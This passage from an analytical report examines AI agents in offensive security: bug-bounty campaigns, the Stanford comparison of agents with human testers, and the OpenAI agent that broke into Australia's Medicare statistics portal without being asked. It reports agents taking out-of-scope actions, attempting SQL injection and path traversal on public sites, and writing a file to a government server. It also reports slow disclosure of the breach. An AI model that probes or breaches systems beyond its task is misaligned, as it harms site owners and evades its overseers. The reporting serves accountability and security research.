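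XBOW's new aim was to test customers' software before its release to the public. It still planned to try out its most experimental features on HackerOne before using them on customers' systems. Companies that run bounty programmes accept some risk from outsiders, but they may not have expected XBOW to try these features on their systems first.

HackerOne has since tightened its rules for businesses. Its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 11 May 2026, require companies to use labelled accounts, name a responsible owner and answer for everything done through the account. Without permission, companies may not train models on data from the platform, use HackerOne's brand in publicity or put confidential details of a flaw into another company's AI tool. XBOW used its campaign for publicity and collected records of the agent's work to improve its models,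 so a company that did the same today might need permission.

The practice of confirming findings before submission has spread. GitHub allows testers in its programme to use AI tools but requires them to validate the output. In *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*, the vendor Pentest-Tools.com reports that an AI tester made confirmed finds at PepsiCo, F5 and the US Department of War. The tester includes a flaw in its report only after exploiting it under controlled conditions. The company claims zero false positives, as Dolan-Gavitt did, but readers can't work out a success rate from a list of well-known organisations.

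Most AI-assisted testing no longer comes from a handful of identifiable agents. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by HackerOne's head of operations, dates the change to February 2026, when more capable models and tools came out. By the third quarter, HackerOne was receiving 130% more reports than a year before. Lee calls January 2026 part of a "human-only" era, but this oversimplifies, since XBOW had already submitted a thousand reports in 2025.

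HackerOne doesn't publish a separate success rate for AI testers in 2026, so the evidence is indirect. According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, the platform received 46,947 submissions in March, 76% more than a year earlier, and roughly a quarter were valid. XBOW's share of valid reports in 2025 was about twice that, though a selective company with its own reviewers should beat an average that includes beginners and spam.

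HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that the share of valid reports had held steady as submissions increased, so owners were learning of more real flaws. The yearly totals only weakly support this. HackerOne counted about 84,900 valid reports in the year to June 2025, and HackerOne (2026) gives 92,194 for the following year, a rise of 9%. If submissions were 76% higher from February to June and the same share were valid, the yearly total should have risen by roughly 30%. HackerOne may not have finished judging the spring's reports by the end of June, which would explain part of the gap. Lee wrote in November that the share of useful reports was now improving.

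Duplicates may limit what further AI testers can add. A fifth of XBOW's reports were duplicates, even though few other agents were running at the time. Lee observes that several people now run similar tools on the same public code and report the same flaws. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that people who use the same leading models share the same blind spots. Her company depends on human testers, so she has an interest in this conclusion, but XBOW's results are at least consistent with it, since one agent with one set of validators sent in hundreds of reports, mostly about a single type of flaw.

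## Agents and human testers compared on a live university network

XBOW's 2025 bug bounty campaign showed that an agent could find flaws on live company sites, but nobody measured how human testers would have done on the same sites in the same time. Lin and colleagues compared agents with people on a university's computer science network, with the university's consent. They paid ten security professionals to look for flaws and gave several AI agents the same task. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

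### Ten professionals and 8,000 machines

The network belonged to Stanford, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, a summary by Gray Swan, an AI security company that employs some of the researchers. It had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, seven of them public and five reachable only through the university's private connection. Most of the machines ran Unix-like systems. The researchers neither added nor removed machines.

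Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account. Several had found critical flaws in software with hundreds of thousands of users. The professionals had access for four days and could work for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only its first ten.

The university's vulnerability disclosure policy banned destructive actions and offered the testers safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith testers who follow set conditions. A researcher watched each agent and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The team reports that no tester, human or AI, went out of scope or did anything unsafe. The university fixed all the flaws before the paper came out.

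Consent also made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about it and approved by hand some actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the results are weak evidence about whether an agent could get past an alert defender. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks.

Each valid flaw earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for technical difficulty. False reports did not affect the score.

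### Second place and seventh place

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this study, and a module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions. One used only GPT-5, while the other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 to carry out the tasks.

| Rank | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
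| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Highest-scoring person | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-highest person | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck during early scanning. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, although both could have run longer.

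The stronger version of ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It also came second on severity alone, and third on both difficulty and the number of valid flaws. But it had only one run, and Lin's team acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical tests. According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with that of one of the best human testers on this network. If the ranked runs used that version, the agent had help that none of the human testers had.

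The agents' reports were much less reliable than the people's. The paper lists 71 reports from the ten people, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. It lists 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, of which six were false and one was a duplicate, even after the checking module had checked them.

The ten people found 49 different valid flaws between them, so the network had at least that many, but nobody found more than 13. Most people found the same two flaws, while most of the others were found by only one or two people. This suggests that many more remained, and that ARTEMIS and the best professionals each missed most of the flaws.

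Scores on hacking puzzles would not have predicted the ranking. On Cybench, a standard set of these puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent, but on the live network it came seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent. ARTEMIS could keep notes, divide up the work and resume after a break, though it gave the model no extra knowledge of security. Those abilities matter more on 8,000 machines than on a puzzle. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that puzzle-style tests can mislead buyers into choosing agents that then fail silently on realistic targets, or rejecting agents that would have done well there.

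### Trouble with screens, and one advantage

ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found that they could take control of a Windows computer through an unprotected web page. ARTEMIS looked at the same system, reported minor errors in its settings and moved on. In another case, it wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

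Working in text helped ARTEMIS in one case. Six of the human testers found a flaw in a server's management page, but none found the same flaw on an older server, whose outdated encryption made modern browsers refuse to open the page. The testers gave up there, while both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and got in.

### What an hour of testing costs

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a human professional. The paper's abstract mentions the second place and compares a price of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh.

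Over ten hours, that comes to about $66 per valid flaw for the stronger version and $30 for the cheaper one. The average person found 6.9 valid flaws, which would cost $87 each at $60 an hour. That rate is based on an average US salary, but the testers in the study earned considerably more.

The agents' costs also exclude pay for the researcher who watched them. Paying someone a professional tester's wage to watch constantly would raise the cheaper version's cost from $30 to about $130 per valid flaw. The people who watched in the study were computer science students, who would cost less, and other owners might accept looser supervision. But the savings depend heavily on how far an owner trusts the agent to work alone on a live system.

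### From a network to a website

The study is weaker evidence about websites than its setting suggests. Most of ARTEMIS's valid findings were default passwords, outdated software, and file shares or directories that anyone could open. These are serious mistakes in setting up machines, but finding them takes little understanding of a website's own code.

Neither version found any cross-site scripting or SQL injection flaws. Three of the ten people found cross-site scripting flaws, and one of them also found an SQL injection flaw on a login page that exposed users' credentials.

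Lin's team later tested whether the GPT-5 version could find four flaws it had missed, including that SQL injection flaw and a cross-site scripting flaw in a staff database. They gave it hints at five levels of detail and up to two hours at each. It found the SQL injection flaw only with the most detailed hints. It found the cross-site scripting flaw with the most detailed hints and with fairly vague ones, but not at the level in between, so luck clearly played a part. The team concludes that the agent could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise where to try them. The results fit that conclusion, but one run per level is weak evidence for it.

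In experiments by the cloud security company Wiz and the AI security lab Irregular, agents also struggled to focus a broad search. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes ten test websites with flaws modelled on real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved nine of them, at an expected cost of less than $10 per success. When the agents received only the domain that hosted all the sites, they solved fewer, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something promising.

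Wiz also used an agent to investigate a real break-in on a live server that showed visitors only a blank error page. The agent started with about five addresses from an earlier scan and spent an hour and some 500 actions attacking them, without success. A human investigator then scanned for more addresses, found an exposed administration page that still had its default password, and got in within about five minutes. The comparison is a little unfair because the investigator had watched the agent fail and used a much longer list of possible addresses, although nothing prevented the agent from running a wider scan.

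### Newer models

The models in Lin's study date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison with similar scoring, but on a test network rather than a live one. Forty people worked for eight hours each, 20 with an AI assistant and 20 without. The researchers also ran the assistant, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on its own.

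The agent made 22 valid findings, while the unaided people averaged 5.6 and half of them made two or fewer. It scored 76 points, well above their average of 26.75 but less than half the 158 scored by the best unaided person, who also beat everyone who had an assistant. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) labels 2026 as the stage at which off-the-shelf models beat human testers, but adds a question mark, which these results justify because the agent beat the typical tester but not the best one.

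It also never got from the outward-facing machines into the internal network. Three of the unaided people did, as did 13 of the 20 who had an assistant. Its failure may partly reflect the choice of model, since *AgentCyberRange* reports that frontier systems made progress through internal networks in its tests.

The agent was far worse than unaided people at staying within scope. Yu and colleagues counted 73 out-of-scope actions by the agent and 8 by all 20 unaided people combined. The 20 people with an assistant took 505, most of them in four people's sessions, so having a person in charge was not enough to keep testing within scope. Lin's team saw no such violations, but its agents were under constant watch. On a live network, any of the agent's 73 out-of-scope actions could have reached a system whose owner had not agreed to testing.

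False reports look easier to fix. In a test lab that imitated a company's Windows network, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) found that 53–72% of an agent's reports were correct without extra checks. The share rose to 90–97% when several models voted on each finding and programs with fixed rules verified it.

### A login code sent to the wrong inbox

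In a smaller case from 2026, involving a website's own code, the security vendor Reflectiz says that during an authorised test its agent found a way around the login of a major insurer with millions of users. The Hacker News published the account on 14 October as *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026).

To verify customers' identities, the insurer's site normally texted a one-time code to the phone number on the account. But the browser's request could specify email instead and supply an address, and the server never checked that the address belonged to the customer. The agent noticed these settings in the site's browser code and guessed that the server might accept them without checking. It had a code sent to its own inbox and used it to log in. An attacker would still have needed some of the customer's identifying details.

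This is a logic error, and a scanner that looks for known warning signs would probably miss it. The server sent a genuine code, the code worked, and no error message appeared. To see the problem, a tester has to understand that the code is supposed to show that someone controls a phone or inbox already linked to the account. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) lists application-specific logic among the things that automated tools still handle badly.

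The story comes from the vendor, Reflectiz, and its links to the company carry a "sponsored" tag. Reflectiz launched its testing agents on 8 September and promoted the finding a week later in a webinar, *Two Ethical Hackers Built a Pentest Agent. Here's What It Found* (2026). The company has described the insurer but not named it, so outsiders cannot ask the insurer to confirm the flaw. Reflectiz also says that the agent found the flaw on its own, but according to the launch announcement (Reflectiz, 2026), its agents start from a map of each site that the company's scanning engine has already built.

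If the account is accurate, the insurer's consent made the test much safer and more useful. The agent could try the whole login, the only way to learn whether the server would reject the address at a later step. Its safeguards stopped the test once the login succeeded, since reading a customer's records would have proved nothing more. Reflectiz then reported the flaw to a company that had agreed to the test, whereas the Illinois researchers had found nobody to report to.

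Consent should also supply a denominator, as it did at Stanford, since Reflectiz presumably knows how many customers' sites its agents have tested.

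## The Australian Medicare statistics portal, June to December 2026

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a live Australian government website. Its users hadn't asked it to look for flaws, and the government hadn't agreed to a search, unlike the owners in the Stanford and insurer cases, who knew about the search and had agreed to it. This was unrequested probing, meaning an agent's search for flaws in a site when neither its user nor the site's owner asked for one.

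OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency responsible for the site about the breach, and the public learned of it after 97 days. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, builds a timeline from these messages. They are better evidence than the press conferences and apologies because officials wrote many of them while still working out what had happened.

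### A statistics form that accepted instructions

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on matters such as spending. Anyone can request a report there and download it without an account.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate government body. It then moved on to the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions" that arrived through the public reporting interface. The agent used this to read parts of the site's internal program files and settings and to list files. It also created a small test file on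 the server and read it back.

A reporting form should let visitors choose only what goes into the report, such as a type of treatment and a range of dates, but the Medicare server treated part of what the agent sent as a command. SQL injection relies on the same mistake, except that the database carries out the command. The Medicare flaw let the agent read and create files on the server itself, so it was at least close to remote code execution, one of the serious types of flaw that XBOW's agent found.

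OpenAI stressed in its email that the agent had needed no private account or password. The portal never asks visitors for either. This was a breach because the server did something other than produce reports. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), an article on a small technology site, argued that the rhetoric about a "hack" went further than the facts, since the portal exists to give out statistics anonymously. This is fair about the statistics, but nobody is supposed to read a server's program files through a statistics form, let alone save a file there. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

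The test file matters because an outsider who can save a file on a server might save a program, and if they can also get the server to run it, they may gain lasting control. A human tester might well write a harmless file and read it back to prove such a flaw. But a test file contains no figures on medical spending, so by this point the agent seems to have been finding out what it could do on the server.

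### What the agent did not reach, and who says so

OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and no evidence that the model deleted data or set up continuing access.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar but more cautious account on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying the agent had accessed "both public and non–public files", but the government did not believe, "at this stage", that it had reached any personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that there was also no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, was still helping with a forensic investigation.

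OpenAI has a record of what its agent did, while Services Australia has the server and knows what each file on it contains. They agree that there is no sign of access to patient records, which is easy to believe because the portal holds only non-sensitive statistics.

The assurance about credentials is harder to judge from outside. The agent read parts of the settings, and settings files often contain the password a program uses to reach its database. OpenAI can search its records for anything that looks like a password, but the agency is better placed to know whether those parts contained one. Albanese's assurance covered personal information, not credentials.

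OpenAI's first public account omitted a detail that its private email had included. Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown treated this as an uncorroborated allegation, because OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI's email had described the test file two weeks earlier. Albanese was therefore right that the agent had written to the server, although the email mentions one file and he spoke of several.

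### Where the 97 days went

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public tip-off inbox | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
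| 14 September | They begin to check whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Some reports give 84 days between the breach and the email because Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. That was the date in California, where it was late morning when the agent got in. But it was still 9 September in California when OpenAI sent the email, so the interval is 83 days in either time zone.

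**Nobody noticed the breach for up to 54 days.** OpenAI says it found the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to the timeline. Without the July incident, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the breach.

Most of this delay was OpenAI's responsibility, since only OpenAI could see both the task it had given the agent and what the agent did. But the agent also sent requests to a government server and left a file there, and Services Australia didn't notice. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Ax Sharma, head of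 research at Manifold Security, told Coker the main lesson was that both sides had failed to detect the breach sooner. He argued that if a laboratory as well funded as OpenAI cannot see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor their agents as they run.

OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days without telling those affected. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to them. It had planned to give agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own post and Guardian reporting.

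An unfinished investigation is a weak reason for keeping quiet about a flaw in a live website. Anyone else could have found the same flaw while OpenAI investigated, and Services Australia could not fix what it did not know about. The email that followed the investigation had only five paragraphs and named a Medicare statistics page and a downloadable report that the flaw affected. If OpenAI had sent a warning that named only the page, the agency could have started looking for the flaw in August. Kwon conceded the point in October, saying that the company had learned to inform people even when its information was partial.

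OpenAI had earlier chances to disclose the Medicare breach. On 5 September it admitted that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then it had known about the Medicare breach for at least 24 days. It emailed Services Australia later that week, though the timing may be a coincidence. Bot Mutiny also relays that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

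The email sat in an inbox for thirty-five and a half hours, and both sides contributed to the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. A daily check should have found the email within about 24 hours, so the staff either overlooked it on the Thursday or did not check at regular intervals.

OpenAI was reporting that its own system had already got in, which called for a phone call to someone who could act on it rather than an email to an inbox for tips. Such an inbox is suitable for strangers reporting possible flaws. Many of those reports lead nowhere, as XBOW's campaign showed, so an agency can reasonably read them in batches. In *Ironia OpenAI*, Stoian (2026) reports for the Romanian news site HotNews that AI had also drafted the email, but the wording did little harm. Services Australia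 confirmed the flaw a week before it first contacted OpenAI, so the email must have contained enough information for the agency to find it.

The agency's security staff began to triage the report on Friday afternoon but didn't start checking the flaw until Monday. The agency has a round-the-clock operations centre, whose analysts continued the checks through Monday night. Presumably nobody on Friday thought the email urgent enough to pass to them. Work to repair and harden the site was under way on Monday. On Tuesday, four days after triage began, the staff confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers.

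Services Australia told the Signals Directorate on the day it confirmed the flaw. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it four days later, nine days after the email. That is slow for a breach of a government system by a foreign company's AI agent. The tabled messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to do so.

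Services Australia took another three days to ask OpenAI for details, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It first asked only two days before Albanese spoke to the press. This is the oddest delay on the government's side. The agency could confirm the flaw on its own, but OpenAI's records would have helped it find out which files the AI agent had read.

Of the 97 days, 83 passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government, and the government took the other 14. Part of the government's delay was justified, because an owner should normally fix a flaw before making it public.

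### Criticism, apology and a law already on the way

Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. He said he had spoken to Altman to express "Australia's extreme concern". Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports his complaints that OpenAI took far too long to tell the government and did so in an unacceptable way. The timeline justifies both complaints, though his own government also handled the email poorly.

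In a brief initial response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Kobie that the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information. In its full apology on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it should have handled its response better and described the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident". It also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

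The same article describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so it was new in that respect. The delays were much less new. Companies have long had to decide whom to call about a breach and how soon to report it when they don't yet know all the facts.

On 6 October Kwon, but not Altman, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, suggests that Altman's absence spared the company some attention. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said that the company had fallen short, should have told those affected much sooner, and had since introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

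OpenAI had described its search for other cases the week before. Information Age reported that the company was using AI models and about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through some 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The work was part of a search for misalignment, meaning behaviour that an AI system's users did not intend. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents at Australian websites beyond those already public.

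A search on that scale is a serious effort, but OpenAI is examining its own agents, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to report. Services Australia independently confirmed the Medicare flaw, which offers some reassurance but doesn't show whether the search missed other incidents.

Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites, because people with bad intentions could direct agents to do deliberately what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. The advice was awkward coming from him, since his company's agent had just broken into an Australian website. But he was right, because the flaw was in the server before the agent arrived, and a hostile visitor could have used it without reporting it.

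The government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and ordered a rapid review of how Australia responds to cyber incidents involving AI. The review would also cover possible law enforcement action and changes to legislation. It was still undecided whether the breach was a crime, and Albanese said he would take advice on referring it to the federal police. By October the government was also reviewing its own IT and security systems.

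Albanese also linked the breach to a law on AI standards that the government plans to introduce in 2027. The breach gave the government a vivid example to use in arguing for the law, which it already wanted. Albanese had promised "clear, consistent and mandatory" national standards in a speech on 15 July, 26 days after the breach but before anyone in the government knew about it, according to the University of Sydney (2026). In *Press conference*, a transcript of remarks after a meeting with state leaders, Albanese said that he and the state leaders would work together on the national AI laws.

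The incident may lead to a legal duty to report cyber incidents that involve AI. The government was considering such a rule, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. So did Anthropic, a competitor whose agents have also broken into other organisations' websites.

If companies had been required to report incidents to a named government office within three days of discovering them, the government would have heard about the Medicare breach by about 15 August instead of 10 September, and the message would not have waited in a public inbox. But the rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company had not yet noticed the breach. To shorten that period, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, and that requirement is harder to write and enforce.

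### How good the case is as evidence

The Medicare breach provides better evidence on some questions about AI agents than the planned experiments do. The site's owner confirmed the flaw using its own penetration testers, but the Illinois researchers could not arrange for the owner of the site they tested to do the same. The target was also a real government system that nobody had prepared for a test. Stanford's IT staff had been warned, but Services Australia's staff had not, and they missed the agent completely. This is a single case on a low-risk public site, so it doesn't show how well agents would perform against a closely watched system.

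People also did very little of the work. XBOW's agent was at about A4 on the scale that Lbath and colleagues use, but the Medicare agent came closer to A5 because it picked its own target. Its users had supplied a research question, and the agent chose a particular server and found a flaw in it. However, the scale describes what a system can do regularly, which one success can't establish.

It is less certain that nobody knew about the flaw. Services Australia evidently did not, since its security chief was still calling it "a potential vulnerability" on 14 September. But OpenAI's description fits both an error in the agency's own code and a published flaw in a standard product that the agency had failed to update equally well. If the flaw had already been published, the AI agent may have recognised a known weakness, which would be a much smaller achievement than finding a new one.

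Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He may have been playing it down, but if he was right, an ordinary scanner might have found the same flaw. Rohlf's complaint about the Illinois paper's missing baseline applies here too. Services Australia could easily check by running a scanner on a copy of the old site, and the result would be worth publishing.

The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to the timeline. The case therefore shows what a model without them could do, but is much weaker evidence of how a customer's agent would handle the same question.

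The case came to light because the agent succeeded. The biggest gap in the evidence is how many websites OpenAI's agents approached in the same period, and how many they probed without success.

The few totals published so far don't fill the gap. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that in September the government thought the agents might have affected three other systems besides the portal. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed non-public data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Dividing those 100 by the billions of runs in OpenAI's review would not give a success rate, because most of the runs probably gave the agent no reason to break into anything, and some of the incidents may not have involved a flaw at all.

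The timeline lists two sites for this one agent. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare but succeeded at the Medicare portal. It may have tried other sites first.

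## Other websites probed by agents that were not asked to

The Medicare breach was one of several cases. In 2026, outside researchers, a British government institute, Anthropic and a man who wanted to book a gym class reported AI agents that had attacked, or tried to attack, systems without being asked to. Most of the attempts on websites were basic and failed, so they are poor evidence of whether agents can find unknown flaws, but better evidence of when agents will look for them unprompted.

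### Attempts on public data sites

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI oversight, published its first findings on 23 September. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses. They found about 30,000 scans that AI agents may have requested, going back to November 2025. Much of this activity looked like agents collecting data to answer research questions. But on three sites, agents that couldn't get the data in the ordinary way turned to attacks.

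A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added two sites in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, this time also drawing on a Portuguese web archive.

| Website | Dates in 2026 | Attack attempts in the records | Link to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | A few, including SQL injection and path traversal | No direct link |
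| Data USA, a free source of US public data | 28 May | A few | Resembles agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 13 of 899 requests | Not confidently attributed |
| US Department of Education's civil rights data | 17 June | One SQL injection attempt among more than 200,000 requests | Circumstantial |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | A few | Resembles the same confirmed agents |

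Path traversal means asking a server for a file outside the folder that the site intends to share.

The Department of Education records are detailed enough to show what the agents were looking for. Their requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The department publishes these figures, but a program must use the site's code numbers for the year, the measure and the state to request them.

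In the 40 seconds before the attack, the agents sent a series of odd values for the state, such as zero, a negative number and nothing at all. Cable and colleagues call the purpose of these requests unclear. The requests could have been an innocent attempt to learn how the codes worked. The agents then tried a textbook SQL injection, adding text meant to make the database ignore the site's filter, but it failed. A person reading the server's log would have had trouble telling when the guessing became an attack.

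The volume of requests might have done more damage than the attack. Spread over the day, 200,000 requests average more than two a second. A spokesperson for the department said it had seen no impact on its services. Transluce had told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt.

In Canada, the agents wanted divorce records from between 1905 and 1911.

### How firmly the attempts point to OpenAI

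The evidence is strongest for the Australian institute, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents targeted Australian government websites. The attempts that Transluce found came at least a day after the Medicare agent had tried the institute's website and moved on, so either the same agent returned or another agent had a similar task.

Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the institute to a large group of agents that posted messages on a German wiki in May and June, because the targets, tactics and timing match. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, instead links the attempts to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. This looks like a mix-up, because Transluce's report names the wiki group and Fortune (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that researchers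 thought the two groups were separate.

Part of the evidence linking the Department of Education requests to OpenAI is that more than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for the company's name. A sender can write anything in a request, and any company can run Google's test. But nobody was looking for stray OpenAI agents in June, so an impostor would have had little reason to fake this evidence.

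Transluce found no sign that any of the attacks worked, but its researchers could see only the requests that two public services had recorded and kept. They could not see private scans, requests that took another route, or the agents' reasoning, so they could have missed successful attacks. For example, they did not find the Medicare breach, which succeeded within days of the attempts on the Department of Education and the institute.

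The activity may have continued after OpenAI tried to stop it. According to Nolan, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models on 18 August, but Transluce found similar activity as late as 16 September. If those agents were OpenAI's, the new controls did not contain them. Nolan adds that the most recent activity seemed to include a failed attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange.

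### Fifty-five websites, far fewer attacks

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data between March and 20 September. The sites included the FBI's crime statistics site, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, according to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. Most of the data was public, and collecting public data is not an intrusion, so the count does not mean 55 attempted break-ins. Collecting public data can still break a site's rules or burden its servers.

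*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes far fewer attempts to get at anything private. At Climate Reanalyzer, a site for climate data, the agents requested configuration files and a backup copy of some of the server's code. Such files can reveal how a site works or contain passwords. The researchers found no evidence that the site returned them. They also could not confirm that the SQL injection attempt on the Department of Education had worked.

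The agents did get into several staging sites, which are copies where owners test changes before making them public. One belonged to the Australian institute. As far as Majid's team knows, all the data the agents retrieved was public. These cases are harder to classify because an agent may not need a flaw to open a staging site that has no login, but the owner probably didn't intend outsiders to use it. Permission to test the main site might well not cover a staging copy.

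OpenAI described much of the activity as "routine research tasks" using publicly available information. This is probably true of most of the 55 sites, but such tasks do not require a site's configuration files.

Smalley notes that no outside experts had confirmed Asymmetric's findings when she wrote. The team did the work in 48 hours, though its report links to archived requests that anyone can inspect. The team also acknowledges that it could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some records had been erased or were inaccessible.

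OpenAI can see much more than either group, so the outsiders' lists are probably incomplete. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the notices OpenAI had sent to over 100 organisations by 26 September concerned "misaligned agent activity". That phrase could also cover conduct much less serious than an attack.

### Security tests that reached outsiders

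In another group of cases, people had asked the agents to hack something only inside a test, but the agents then targeted real organisations.

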